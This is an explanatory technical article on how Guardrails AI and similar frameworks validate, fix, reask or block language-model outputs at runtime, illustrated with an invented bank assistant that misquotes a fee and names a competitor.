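# Validators for language model outputs: how Guardrails AI and similar code frameworks check, chain and correct responses at runtime

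## What it means to check a model's output in code

A validator is code that checks the output of a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. The validator returns pass or fail before the application shows the text to anyone or acts on it. On a fail, it also returns an error message and sometimes a corrected version of the text. Typical validators check for insults, competitors' names, invented facts and leaked personal data. Developers seldom use one validator alone, and frameworks such as Guardrails AI let them attach several to the same model call. Guardrails AI is an open-source Python library that grew out of applications Shreya Rajpal was building at the end of 2022.

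In an invented example, a customer named Maria Lopez logs in to her bank's website and asks the assistant there what the Gold account costs. The assistant writes: "Hello Maria Lopez, the Gold account costs £4 a month, cheaper than Northbank's. Call us on 020 7946 0018." The fee is wrong, because the bank's tariff sheet lists it as £6, and the reply names a competitor, which bank policy forbids. The personal name and phone number are acceptable, because the name is the customer's own and the number is the bank's public line. However, a validator that searches for anything shaped like a name or a phone number may flag both.

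### Why an application checks a model that is already well trained

The bank rents its model from another company, sending text to that company's server and getting text back. It has no access to the weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the model writes. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason why developers turned to outside checks, since methods that change the model itself require retraining, which is expensive and impossible with a closed model. The bank can still change the prompt. In *Guaranteed quality and structure in LLM outputs*, a Latent Space podcast interview from May 2023, Rajpal recalled that prompting had been the only tool available, and that writing instructions in capitals and adding exclamation marks had helped only so much.

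Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) point out in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that a prompt can request a behavior but cannot guarantee it, and that a small change in phrasing or order can produce a quite different reply. They add that training provides only statistical assurances, because the training examples cover a small sample of the conversations people can have with a model.

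The output also varies from one call to the next. Developers are used to software interfaces that return the same answer to the same request. In *Trust, but Verify*, Rajpal (2023) contrasted these with language models, whose outputs are stochastic, or partly random. Maria Lopez may be told £4, and the next customer to ask the same question may be told £6. A prototype can therefore look reliable to its builder and fail once somebody else tries it, which is the problem Rajpal set out to solve.

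Better models narrow this gap but do not close it, because some errors depend on the bank's own rules and prices. The model's supplier did not train it on the rule against naming Northbank, and the bank can change its tariff sheet overnight. Etikala (2026), in *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI*, also uses a banking assistant to argue for outside checks, since an agent may call tools, follow its standing instructions and answer questions about its subject, and still not be safe to release to users. The business bears the cost of a wrong answer, such as an incorrect monthly fee. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), courts, regulators and insurers are making companies pay for chatbot answers that are invented but sound like policy.

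### Validators, guards and the two sides of a model call

Guardrails AI's documentation page *Validators* describes a validator as a method that encodes criteria and tests a value against them. The method returns a "PassResult", usually with the value unchanged, or a "FailResult". The criteria can be very simple. One example in Guardrails AI's *The Future of AI Reliability Is Open and Collaborative* (2024) requires a name to start with a capital letter and continue in lower case, so "Sarah" passes and "john" fails.

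A guard is the object that wraps the model call and runs a set of validators on its input or output. The Guardrails AI code page shows a guard with two validators, one for competitors' names and one for toxic language. The proverb about an apple a day passes both. A rude sentence announcing that Apple has released a new iPhone fails both, and the error message includes the competitor's name and the offending words. The developer chooses what the guard does after a failure, called the failure action, by setting the on_fail parameter for each validator.

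Validators can run before or after the model call. In Guardrails AI's *Guards*, the developer attaches them to "output" (the default), to "messages" (the conversation sent to the model), or to a single field of a structured reply. An input check at the bank might stop a customer's card number from reaching the model's supplier. It could not catch the £4 error, which does not exist until the model writes it, so this example relies mostly on output checks.

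Dong and colleagues define the wider term "guardrail" as an algorithm that takes a model's inputs or outputs and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk. A validator determines whether to act, and the guard and its failure actions largely determine how. Dong and colleagues add that the hard part is often settling the requirements, which differ between countries and between a company's internal and public uses. In the bank's reply, for example, code can easily find the phone number, but somebody at the bank has to decide which numbers the assistant may give out.

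### Thresholds and the two ways of being wrong

Many validators compute a score, often with a small trained classifier, and compare it with a threshold to decide whether the output passes or fails. One example in Guardrails AI's documentation sets the threshold of its toxic-language validator to 0.5. Databricks, whose data platform can run the same validator, uses 0.7. A sentence that scores 0.6 fails under the first setting and passes under the second.

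A false positive is an acceptable output that a validator rejects, such as a message to Maria Lopez in which the bank's detector flags her own name. A false negative, or miss, is a bad output that a validator passes. For example, if the bank's list of competitors contains only "North Bank" and the validator looks for an exact match, it will pass "Northbank".

Two ratios describe how often these errors occur. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly bad, and recall is the share of bad cases that the validator flags:

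precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

In a hypothetical test, staff at the bank read 1,000 replies and find 20 that disclose another customer's data. The validator flagged 60 replies, including 15 of the 20. Its precision is 15/60, or 25%, and its recall is 15/20, or 75%. It missed five leaks and raised 45 false alarms, many of them perhaps over the bank's own phone number. Overall accuracy would hide these errors, because the validator classified 950 of the 1,000 replies correctly, or 95%, while code that passed every reply would have scored 98% despite missing all 20 leaks.

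If a higher score means a more suspicious text, lowering the threshold flags more replies. Recall then rises or stays the same, and precision usually falls. How far to lower the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. hamel.dev's *What’s the difference between guardrails & evaluators?* notes that users see these checks when they fire, so teams treat false positives as production bugs and keep the rules conservative. That argument is weaker for a bank when the failure is revealing another customer's account number, because one miss may do more harm than wrongly blocking dozens of greetings.

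### What validators are not

Several other techniques constrain what a model writes, and products often combine them with validators under the name "guardrails". They differ in when they act and what information they can use.

**Constrained decoding** enforces a format while the model is generating. At each step the model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, which are short pieces of text, and the decoding software removes every token that would break the format. Ramnauth and colleagues cite Outlines, a library that turns patterns and data schemas into decoding procedures that guarantee valid syntax. This guarantee is stronger than any later check can give, because malformed output is never produced, but it mostly concerns form. A grammar could force the assistant to write the fee as a pound sign followed by digits, but both "£4" and "£6" would satisfy it. The method also requires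 control over token selection, which a developer who rents a model may not have. Guardrails AI added constrained decoding as a separate feature in version 0.5.0, for models from the open repository Hugging Face.

**Guard models and moderation services** are classifiers that sort text into categories of harm. Meta's Llama Guard is a model that developers can run themselves, and OpenAI's Moderation API is a hosted service. Mozilla.ai's *Guardrails* catalogues dozens of such tools that code can call through one interface, including LLM judges, which are language models prompted to decide whether a text meets a stated criterion. A validator may send text to any of these tools, then convert the label or score it receives into pass or fail. The code for this conversion can have bugs. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, the manual of a similar Python framework, warns that a check which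 returns the bare label "unsafe" lets the text through, because Python counts any non-empty string as true.

Fixed taxonomies and finite labeled datasets also limit what a guard model can cover, as Ramnauth and colleagues observe. No general list of harms includes a mention of Northbank, but some newer classifiers and judges accept a written policy from the developer, which could include one.

**Dialogue-flow languages** steer the conversation. The best-known example is Colang, part of NVIDIA's toolkit NeMo Guardrails. The paper *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that sits between the user and the model. The program first has the model restate the user's message as a short standard phrase. It then looks for a flow the developer has written for that phrase, or lets the model choose the next step if there is none. Finally, it has the model write a reply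 that fits the step. In one of the paper's examples, a flow sends questions about math and distances to an external calculation service, and the model answers from the result. The bank could send every question about fees to its tariff database in the same way, so the assistant would have the £6 figure before it wrote anything, whereas a validator works only on the finished text.

The two products overlap more than the two ideas do. The 2023 toolkit already checked finished replies for harmful content and factual accuracy, and NVIDIA's *Guardrails Concepts* now presents NeMo Guardrails as configurable safety checks on inputs and outputs. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, since version 0.24.0 a check can return an explicit decision to allow, block or transform a text, similar to a validator's pass, fail and corrected value.

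**Offline evaluation** may run the same code at a different time. hamel.dev separates guardrails, which sit in the path of the response and typically have a few milliseconds to finish, from evaluators, which run afterwards, feed dashboards and regression tests, and block nothing. Databricks shows Guardrails AI's toxicity and personal-data validators scoring a file of test answers. One of those answers gives a support address and phone number, which a company would want to publish, so a test like this could reveal the bank's false alarm before it affected a customer. hamel.dev would leave factual correctness mostly to evaluators, since simple rules cannot measure it. The drawback is that an evaluator comparing the bank's replies with the tariff sheet overnight will find the £4 only the day after Maria Lopez has read it.

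### From an XML file to a catalogue of validators

Rajpal told Latent Space that the first version of Guardrails AI used Python classes, which seemed too verbose for describing what an output should look like, and that XML, the tag-based format related to HTML, felt cleaner and closer to English. The result was a document format called RAIL, short for "Reliable AI markup Language". Guardrails AI's *Use Guardrails via RAIL* explains that a RAIL file sets out the structure of the expected output, the type of each field, the criteria the field must meet and the corrective action if it fails. In its example about bank charges, each fee has a value, a one-line explanation and a name that must be two words in lower case. If the name fails the two-word test, Guardrails AI sends the model back for another attempt, but if it fails the lower-case test, Guardrails AI only logs the failure.

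Guardrails AI published an alpha release of the package with an example about bank runs. The release added the specification from the early file to the prompt to describe the output to the model, then enforced the same specification on the response. The wrapper worked with any function that took and returned text, so it didn't depend on the model's supplier.

Many programmers disliked XML, and Rajpal had already promised a code-first version in the May 2023 interview. On September 7, 2023, Guardrails AI (2023) announced version 0.2.0 with support for Pydantic, a Python library for declaring the fields in a piece of data and their types. Programmers could now declare validators beside the fields in their application's own code. In December, *Announcing Guardrails AI 0.3.0* (Rajpal, 2023) introduced checks on inputs, along with validators for competitors' names and toxic language. These additions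 shifted the library's focus from the shape of data toward the content of free text.

The public Hub opened on February 15, 2024, as a place to find and share validators. According to Guardrails AI's *Migrating to 0.4.0*, version 0.4.0 removed the validators from the core package so that developers could install only those they needed, and made plain text the default. RAIL files still work. The validators became public Python packages in 2026.

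In November 2026, Guardrails AI's *The Guardrails Hub* listed 65 validators, which users could filter by eight risk categories. Seven validators show no category. The listing abbreviates long sets of tags, so the counts below are minimums.

| Risk category | Validators, at least | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Brand risk | 17 | Competitor Check, Bias Check, Quotes Price |
| Etiquette | 13 | Toxic Language, Restrict To Topic, Llama Guard |
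| Formatting | 12 | Regex Match, Valid Length, Two Words |
| Factuality | 6 | Provenance NLI, Wiki Provenance, Valid Address |
| Data leakage | 5 | Detect PII, Internal Domains |
| Code exploits | 3 | Web Sanitization, Endpoint Is Reachable |
| Jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) | 2 | Detect Prompt Injection |
| Invalid code | none visible | |

The categories are a loose guide. Detect Jailbreak is listed under brand risk, and Responsiveness Check is listed under factuality, though its description is about politeness. One entry guards against negative statements about a single company, Sky Electric. A validator's name can also suggest that it checks more than it does. Quotes Price tests only whether a text contains a price, so the bank's reply passes with £4 and would pass with £6. To check the fee, the bank needs a validator that compares the reply with a source, and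 it has to supply the tariff sheet. Competitor Check likewise needs a list that includes Northbank. Detect PII needs neither. It looks for personally identifiable information, such as names, addresses and account numbers, and is the validator most likely to flag the customer's name.

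## How a guard runs and what it does when a check fails

### What a validator receives and returns

Detect PII, Quotes Price and the other validators on the Hub share one interface, so a guard can run any of them the same way. According to Guardrails AI's *Validation*, the reference for that interface, a validator takes two arguments, a value and metadata. The value is the text or single field to check. The metadata is a Python dictionary (a set of named entries) that carries information the application has only at the time of the call, such as today's fee from the bank's tariff sheet. All the validators on a guard read the same dictionary. In one Guardrails AI example, it holds source texts for a fact-checking validator and a list of data types for Detect PII.

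A PassResult can include a value_override, which replaces the value even though the check succeeded, but few validators use it. A FailResult has these fields:

- error_message, a text that explains the failure
- fix_value, an optional corrected value
- error_spans, an optional list of the segments that caused the failure, each with a start position, an end position and a reason

Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions* runs Detect PII on a sentence in which John Doe gives his name and email address. The output shows one span, from 18 to 26, which covers "John Doe" (Python counts characters from zero and excludes the end position). It shows no span for the email address, although the same validator's fix masks both the name and the address. An application that blacked out only the spans would leave the email address visible.

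Neither result has a field for a score, so the score a validator compared with its threshold is lost unless the validator's code puts it in the message or the result's metadata. In Mozilla.ai's library, by contrast, every guardrail returns the same object, which contains the verdict and optional fields for a score, an explanation, spans, a modified text and an action, according to *Types*, a page of the library's manual. A bank could use the scores to see how many replies had narrowly passed.

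### A custom validator, line by line

To check the fee for the Gold account, the bank can write its own validator. A minimal version looks like this:

```python
import re
from guardrails.validators import (
    FailResult, PassResult, Validator, register_validator,
)
from guardrails.classes.validation.validation_result import ErrorSpan

@register_validator(name="gold-fee", data_type="string")
class GoldFee(Validator):
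    def _validate(self, value, metadata):
        fee = metadata["gold_fee"]
        found = re.search(r"£\d+", value)
        if found is None or found.group() == fee:
            return PassResult()
        return FailResult(
            error_message=f"The Gold account costs {fee} a month, not {found.group()}.",
            fix_value=value[:found.start()] + fee + value[found.end():],
            error_spans=[ErrorSpan(start=found.start(), end=found.end(),
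                                   reason="wrong fee")],
        )
```

The imports load Python's pattern-matching module and the classes that Guardrails AI supplies. The line beginning with @ registers the validator under a name and declares that it checks strings. The class line makes GoldFee a kind of Validator, so it inherits the code that handles the on_fail setting. The method's name starts with an underscore because Guardrails AI reserves the name validate for a wrapper that adds processing around the check.

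The method's first line reads the correct fee from the metadata. If the application did not supply it, Python raises an error and the check never runs. The next line searches the reply for the first pound sign followed by digits. If there is no such amount, or the amount equals the correct fee, the validator returns a pass. Otherwise it returns a failure. The error message gives both fees, the fix value is the original text with the wrong fee replaced by the correct one, and the error span marks the wrong fee's position in the original text.

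A guard can then apply the validator to the reply that the model wrote for Maria Lopez:

```python
guard = Guard().use(GoldFee(on_fail="noop"))
result = guard.validate(reply, metadata={"gold_fee": "£6"})
```

The validator finds "£4" at positions 42 to 44 and fails the reply. It would pass several other wrong replies, though, because "four pounds" contains no pound sign, the pattern stops at the decimal point and reads "£6.50" as "£6", and the search returns only the first match.

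The wording of the error message also affects the result, because a reask sends it to the model. GoldFee's message includes the correct fee, so the model can copy it, whereas "wrong fee" alone would leave the model to guess again. Some of Guardrails AI's own samples contain mistakes in the message or the correction. In *Validator OnFail Actions*, a validator for swear words deletes the offending word before it builds the message, so the message quotes a text with nothing wrong in it. One sample in *Custom Validators* fails a text whose toxicity score is above the threshold but reports that the score is below it. Another sample there passes its corrected text under the name on_fix instead of fix_value, so the guard has no correction to apply.

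A developer who wants a second validator on the same reply should list both in one call to `use`. Since version 0.9.0, a second call for the same target overwrites the first, according to Guardrails AI's migration guide. The custom-validator guide still chains two calls, one for a toxicity classifier and then one for a word list. In a current version, that code would run only the word list, and no failure would alert the developer that the classifier was gone.

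### From the model call to the result

When the application runs a guard, Guardrails AI's code follows a fixed loop in which it calls the model, parses the output, validates it and, if the developer allows, asks the model again. Guardrails AI says this order saves resources, because static checks that use few resources come first, and a failure there ends the attempt before more demanding checks begin.

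The application can enter the loop at two points. It can call the guard instead of the model, and the guard then sends the messages to the model and handles the answer. Or it can call the model itself and pass the finished text to the guard with `parse` or `validate`, so the guard skips the first model call. Guardrails AI's *The Guard* shows both routes and a mixed one, in which the application makes the first call and the guard makes any repeat calls.

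If the model provider returns an error, the loop stops and raises an exception. The documentation is inconsistent about whether the call is retried first. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* still describes automatic retries after timeouts and rate limits, with waits of up to 60 seconds. According to Guardrails AI's account of the loop, those retries applied only to an old version of OpenAI's library and ended with version 0.5.0. An application on a current version should include its own retry code.

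Parsing matters mostly for structured output, where the application wants named fields and not a paragraph. Suppose the bank's website shows the fee in a box of its own and asks the model for three fields: the account, the monthly fee as a whole number, and a message to the customer. The model first writes a sentence warning that it could not find the current tariff, and then writes this, in the text format JSON:

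```json
{"account": "Gold", "monthly_fee": "4",
 "message": "The Gold account costs £4 a month.",
 "confidence": "low"}
```

Guardrails AI's parser changes this output in three ways before any validator runs. It extracts the JSON and drops the surrounding text, including the warning about the tariff. It prunes fields the bank did not ask for, unless the developer has allowed extra ones, so "confidence" disappears. It then coerces values to the declared types where it can, so the string "4" becomes the number 4.

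The loop then verifies the output against the schema, which specifies the required fields and the type of each. If the model had left out "account", the loop would end this attempt and produce what Guardrails AI calls a SkeletonReask, a request to write the structure again. The validators would not run on the faulty output, so its content could be unacceptable even if the log contained no validator failures. Here all three fields are present with the right types, so the output passes this check.

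The prompt may not include the schema that the model's output has to satisfy. Older versions of Guardrails AI sometimes added formatting instructions to the prompt automatically, which confused developers who had not asked for them. Version 0.6.0 ended this, according to Guardrails AI's *Migrating to 0.6.0*, so developers now have to add the instructions themselves. Those who upgrade without doing this may see many more schema failures from the same model.

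Then the validators run. A developer can apply a validator to a single field by giving the field's path, such as "$.name". Guardrails AI's *Migrating to 0.5.0* gives the example of a record for "john doe", aged 30. The age passes a range check from 0 to 100, but the name fails a pattern that requires capital letters. The bank could put a similar range check on the monthly fee. With limits of 0 and 50, it would pass the fee of 4, since it tests only whether the number is plausible.

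When a validator fails, the guard carries out that validator's failure action by replacing the failed value with a corrected value, a marker to remove or withhold it, or a marker to ask the model for it again (a reask). If any value needs a reask and the developer has allowed it, the guard builds a new prompt that describes what was wrong and starts the loop again. The loop ends when the output passes or the reasks run out. The default limit is one reask when the guard calls the model, so one customer request can require two model calls.

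The caller receives an object that contains the raw output, the validated output, a true-or-false field called validation_passed and any error message. If all the reasks failed, the object also includes the reask that the guard would have sent next. According to Guardrails AI's *History and Logs*, the guard's history keeps a fuller record of each run, with one entry for the first attempt and one for each reask. Each entry contains the raw text, the parsed text, every validator's result and the number of tokens used. For each validator, the history also stores the value before and after the check and the check's start and end times.

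The history keeps the raw text even when the guard masks a name or withholds the whole reply, so a bank that exports the history to a logging service may copy the personal data that Detect PII removed.

### The eight failure actions

Guardrails AI defines seven built-in failure actions, and developers can supply their own function as an eighth. The table shows the result of applying each action to the same reply, which quotes Maria Lopez £4 for the Gold account and fails GoldFee. The history always records the failure and the raw reply, and the last column lists anything else it records.

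| Action | What the guard does | What the caller receives | What else the log records |
|---|---|---|---|
| noop | Nothing | The £4 reply, unchanged, with validation_passed set to false | Nothing |
| exception | Raises an error | No reply, only the error and its message | The exception |
| fix | Substitutes the fix value | The reply with £6 in place of £4 | The £6 text |
| filter | Removes the failed field from structured output | The other fields, or an empty response if the output is plain text | The remaining fields |
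| refrain | Withholds the whole output | Python's empty value, None | Nothing |
| reask | Sends the model the error message and asks for another reply | The new reply, if it passes | A second attempt with its own results |
| fix_reask | Applies the fix, checks the result, and reasks only if it fails | The reply with £6 | The £6 text |
| custom | Calls the developer's function with the failed text and the FailResult | Whatever the function returns, such as "Please see our tariff page" | The function's text |

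Because each validator has its own action, the bank can mask an account number, log a clumsy phrase and block a wrong fee within one guard. If several validators fail at once, the guard uses a fixed priority to reconcile their actions.

The fix and fix_reask actions need a fix value, which not every validator computes. A reask needs access to the model and the original messages, so it cannot run in a guard that receives only finished text.

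Filter is meant for structured output and acts on one field at a time. If the fee field fails, the website receives the account name and the message without the fee, so the fee box on the page stays empty. Maria Lopez still reads in the message that the account costs £4, because the validator on the fee field did not check the message. The bank would need GoldFee on the message as well.

Refrain and exception both keep the £4 from reaching the customer. Refrain returns normally with an empty value, so code that inserts the value into a greeting without checking it could show the customer the word "None". An exception interrupts the program, so code that doesn't handle it is more likely to produce an error page than a strange sentence.

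A custom function can respond in ways the built-in actions cannot. The bank's function could look up the fee, write a standard sentence about it and notify the team that maintains the prompt. If the function returns ordinary text, the guard treats that text as a fix and uses it as the validated output.

If the developer sets no action for a failed check, current versions raise an exception. Before version 0.6.0 the default was noop, which let the text through. Guardrails AI said it changed the default because new users could attach a validator, see a bad text pass and conclude that the validator was broken. The old default still appears in some of the documentation. A code comment in the guide to failure actions names noop as the default, and Guardrails AI's *Regex Match* (2024), the Hub page of a pattern-matching validator, lists on_fail="noop" among its settings. Setting the action explicitly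 each time is safer than relying on either default.

### Why Guardrails AI recommends exceptions for complex applications

Guardrails AI considers fixes and reasks useful for simple cases but recommends exceptions as an application grows, because an exception returns control to the application, which can then choose its next step based on the error and on which validators failed. With fix or reask, the guard takes the same preset action each time the validator fails.

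For the bank, the right response to a failure varies a good deal. A wrong fee has a known correct answer in the tariff database. A rude sentence may be worth a second attempt by the model. If the reply contains another customer's account number, the bank probably wants to end the conversation and alert its staff. The application can express all this in ordinary code:

```python
try:
    result = guard(model=MODEL, messages=messages,
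                   metadata={"gold_fee": "£6"})
    send(result.validated_output)
except ValidationError:
    failures = guard.history.last.failed_validations
    names = {f.validator_name for f in failures}
    if "GoldFee" in names:
        send(answer_from_tariff_database())
    else:
        pass_to_staff()
```

The guard runs inside the try block, and the line that sends the reply comes after it. If a validator fails, Python skips that line and jumps to the except block, which reads the history to find which validators failed and picks a response. If the developer forgets the except block, the request crashes, which is bad for the customer, but the customer never sees the wrong fee.

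Exceptions also suit input checks, because the application can catch the error and ask the customer to resend the message without, say, a card number.

The approach has two drawbacks. The guard raises an exception when it evaluates the first failure, so other validators may not have finished and the list of failures can be incomplete. If a reply contained both a wrong fee and a leaked account number, the code above might handle only the wrong fee, and the bank would never alert its staff to the leak. Reading the last entry of the history is also risky, because if one guard object serves many customers at once, that entry could belong to another customer's request.

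Exception messages can also expose personal data. In Guardrails AI's example, the exception that Detect PII raises repeats the entire sentence, including John Doe's name and email address. The example prints the error to a log, as many programs routinely do, and so stores the personal data the check was meant to catch.

An application that needs the complete list of failures can use noop for every validator. The guard then runs all the checks and changes nothing. As with exceptions, the application decides what to do about a failure, but it has more information to work with. However, if the developer forgets to test validation_passed, every failed reply goes out, which exceptions would prevent. For that reason, exceptions are the better choice for a team that is still learning the library.

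### When validated output is still wrong

validated_output is the text that remains after parsing, validation and the failure actions. Despite its name, it may not have passed its checks, and it can be wrong in ways that the caller does not see.

After the fix to the £4 reply, Maria Lopez reads that the Gold account costs £6 a month, "cheaper than Northbank's". If Northbank charges £5, the comparison was consistent with the wrong fee but is false now that the fee is right. GoldFee passes the corrected reply because it checks only the amount. Setting the action to fix_reask would not help, since the second check also covers only the amount.

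Several fixes in Guardrails AI's documentation could change a meaning in the same way. One sample validator requires a text to begin with the letter "a" and fixes a failure by adding one, so "typical" would become "atypical". Competitor Check, according to Guardrails AI's Hub listing, filters out competitors' names, which could leave the fragment "cheaper than 's" in the bank's reply. Another example requires the quantity in a fast-food order to be between 1 and 10, with fix as the action if the check fails. If the fix moved a number to the nearest limit, a customer who ordered 12 burgers would get 10, and the order would look valid.

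Masking is safer because the reader can see that something is missing, as when Detect PII replaces the name and address in John Doe's sentence with placeholders. Lower-casing a label is also harmless in most applications. Fixes are dangerous when they replace one plausible value with another, or change part of a sentence that the rest depends on.

The plain fix action does not check its own result either. Guardrails AI prints the results of a sample validator that requires lower-case text. For "Hello World", it returns a failure with "hello world" as the fix. According to a comment in the sample, "123" should pass, but the printed result is a failure with "123" as the fix, probably because Python does not count a string without letters as lower case. With fix as the action, the guard would replace the text with an identical string that fails the same check. The fix_reask action would detect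 the second failure, but would then ask the model to repair text that had nothing wrong with it.

After a fix, the validation_passed flag doesn't show that the original output failed. In Guardrails AI's example, the flag is true once Detect PII has masked the sentence. A dashboard that counted this flag would show no failures even if the model leaked names in every reply and the validator masked them. To find the model's own error rate, the bank has to count the failed validations in the history.

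Noop sets the flag accurately but leaves unsafe text unchanged. An example in the same guide runs Detect PII on John Doe's sentence with noop and prints "guarded just fine", then shows that validation failed and the validated output is identical to the raw output. Noop is useful for testing a new validator on live traffic, because the bank can measure false positives without blocking anyone. The bank has to end the trial at some point, but a validator left on noop looks the same in the list of validators as one that blocks.

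Type coercion can hide an error before validation begins. The bank asked for the monthly fee as a number, but the model wrote the string "4", which the parser converted. The schema check and the validators received only the number 4, so they reported no failure. For a single fee this is convenient, and converting the string in code takes far less computation than another model call. But coercion can also hide a change in the model's behavior. If a supplier changed its model so that it followed the requested format less closely, the bank's pass rate would stay the same until the model wrote something the parser could not convert, such as "four".

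Coercion can also destroy information when the schema is wrong. For example, if a developer declares an eight-digit account number as an integer, a parser that uses Python's ordinary conversion will turn the model's correct output, "00482913", into 482913. The validated output then contains an account number that does not exist.

PtcRunner, a small library for the programming language Elixir, is more open about coercion. When it converts the string "42" to a number, it also returns a warning that describes the conversion, and its strict mode for testing refuses to convert. Guardrails AI lists an option to switch coercion off as something still to add. Until then, the bank can compare the raw and parsed outputs in the history. The raw output still contains the quotation marks around the 4, the discarded "confidence" field and the model's warning about the tariff.

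## Validators for policy violations

A policy violation is a breach of a rule written by an application's operator. The bank's assistant breaks such a rule when it names Northbank, even though the sentence is legal and polite and would be fine on a price-comparison site. Operators write these rules in ordinary language for people to read, so somebody has to turn each rule into a yes-or-no test before a validator can enforce it.

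### What a rule loses when it becomes a test

Red Hat's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) defines a rail, the word for a single check in NeMo Guardrails, as any function that returns a yes-or-no decision about a text. One of its examples tests whether a text is longer than 100 characters. A rule such as "do not disparage competitors" is much further from that form. Suppose the bank's marketing department wrote that sentence, and the developers replaced it with "do not name a competitor" because code can search for a name. The two rules disagree about some replies:

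| Sentence in a reply | Disparages a competitor | Names a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| "Northbank treats its customers badly." | Yes | Yes |
| "Our branch is next door to Northbank." | No | Yes |
| "Unlike some banks, we don't hide our fees." | Yes | No |
| "The Gold account costs £6 a month." | No | No |

The name test rejects harmless directions to a branch and passes the dig about hidden fees. The validator the bank would probably use offers only this narrower test, according to its Hub page, Guardrails AI's *Competitor Check*. The bank may still prefer the name test because anyone can see whether a reply contains "Northbank", while two members of staff could disagree about whether "cheaper than Northbank's" is disparaging or just informative.

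The yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how serious a violation is, so a mild price comparison and a crude insult both fail. The test can take context, such as the customer's question, into account only if the application includes it in the metadata.

### Fuzzy matching: Ban List

The simplest policy validator searches for forbidden words. An exact search for "North Bank" misses "Northbank", so Ban List uses fuzzy search, which also accepts near matches. A common way to measure nearness is edit distance, the number of single characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. A fuzzy search based on edit distance works like this:

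1. The developer supplies the banned words and a maximum distance.
2. The code converts the reply and the list to lower case.
3. It compares each banned word with every stretch of the reply of about the same length.
4. If any distance is at or below the maximum, the validator fails the reply.

"North Bank" becomes "Northbank" with one deletion, so a maximum of 1 is enough to catch it and most single-letter typing errors. With short names, the same maximum can produce false matches. If the bank had a competitor named Halo, the search would also flag "hall" and "halt".

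This kind of search needs no trained model, and its error message can include the matched word, so the developer can see why a reply failed. It cannot recognize a paraphrase such as "the bank across the road", no matter how large the maximum distance is.

### Entity detection: Competitor Check

Companies often go by names that look nothing alike. The DeepLearning.AI lesson *Preventing competitor mentions* gives the example of JPMorgan and JPMC, which are five edits apart, too many for a fuzzy search on a four-letter name. The lesson builds a competitor validator that tries a cheap method first and goes on to more expensive ones only if it finds nothing:

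1. The validator searches for an exact match with a listed competitor. If it finds one, it fails the reply immediately.
2. Otherwise, a named-entity recognition model extracts the names in the text, such as those of people and organizations.
3. An embedding model converts each name into a list of numbers, arranged so that names with similar meanings or uses get similar numbers.
4. The validator compares these numbers with those of the known competitors and fails the reply if any similarity exceeds a threshold.

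A response containing "Northbank" would fail at the exact search. One containing an abbreviation such as "NBK" would pass that search and reach the embedding comparison, which might not connect the abbreviation with Northbank because an embedding model contains little information about an obscure company's nicknames.

The validator on the Hub may do less than the one in the lesson. Apart from Guardrails AI itself, its only listed dependency is nltk, a general text-processing library. The bank should therefore list every variant of a competitor's name it can think of and test a few that it left out.

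Protect AI, which publishes a similar framework, reverses the order. According to its *Ban Competitors Scanner*, a model first identifies the organizations in a text, and the code then looks them up in a list that should include all common variations of each name. This helps with a competitor like Halo, because the model can often distinguish the company from the ring of light. But if the model doesn't recognize a name as an organization, the code never looks it up, even if the exact name is on the list.

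Correcting a mention of a competitor can do more harm than leaving it in. The fix in Guardrails AI's *Check if a competitor is named* removes every sentence that contains a competitor's name, while the fix in the Hub listing removes only the name. The assistant's reply has the greeting, the fee and the comparison in one sentence, so if that whole sentence were removed, Maria Lopez would receive only "Call us on 020 7946 0018."

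### A trained classifier: Toxic Language

OPEA's *Toxicity Detection Microservice*, the manual for another open-source tool, defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language "likely to make someone leave a conversation". A developer cannot write that definition as a search pattern, because no list could include every way of being rude, but a model can learn an approximation of it from comments that people have labeled.

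The Toxic Language validator uses toxic-bert, a model from the open-source project Detoxify. The model computes a confidence for each of seven labels: toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threat, insult, identity attack and sexually explicit content. The validator fails the text if any of these exceeds a threshold, which is 0.5 by default. That value worked best in Guardrails AI's own experiments, according to its *Toxic Language*.

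The developer also chooses how much text the validator scores at a time. With the "sentence" option, it scores each sentence separately, and its fix removes the toxic ones and keeps the rest. With the "full" option, it scores the whole text and, if the text is toxic, replaces it with an empty string. Scoring by sentence makes the validator less likely to miss one insult in a long, polite reply, but the model then scores each sentence without the surrounding text.

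An older Guardrails AI guide, *Check whether an LLM-generated response contains toxic language*, describes the same validator with a different model, unbiased-toxic-roberta, and a default threshold of 0.25. A developer who relied on the defaults could get different verdicts after an upgrade without changing any code. It is safer to set the threshold explicitly, pin the package version and rerun the validator on a set of test replies before upgrading.

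A classifier like this applies the labelers' idea of toxicity, which may differ from the bank's. "Northbank treats its customers badly" breaks the marketing department's rule but contains no abuse, so toxic-bert would probably give it a low score. Lowering the threshold enough to catch it would also flag many ordinary complaints. To train a classifier on its own rule, the bank would have to collect and label its own examples.

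### Models that read a policy: Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and LLM Critic

An LLM judge can take the bank's rule as written. The Hub's LLM Critic grades a reply against criteria that the developer provides. A judge of this kind usually works as follows:

1. The validator inserts the criteria and the reply into a prompt.
2. The judge writes a score for each criterion, sometimes with a reason.
3. The validator's code extracts the scores from the judge's answer.
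4. The code compares them with the minimum and returns pass or fail.

Cloudera's *LLM judge in Guardrails* describes a similar product that blocks a request that scores below the pass threshold. A high score from such a judge means good text, whereas a high score from Toxic Language means bad text. Raising the threshold therefore makes the judge stricter but the toxicity classifier more lenient, which is easy to get wrong when replacing one with the other.

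The criterion could read: "Fail the reply if it criticizes another bank, by name or by implication. Pass neutral mentions." A capable judge could probably classify all four sentences in the table correctly. Its verdict on "cheaper than Northbank's" would be less predictable, because the criterion doesn't define criticism. The bank can improve the criterion by adding correctly labeled examples of price comparisons, but it must first decide whether such comparisons count as criticism, which the marketing department left open.

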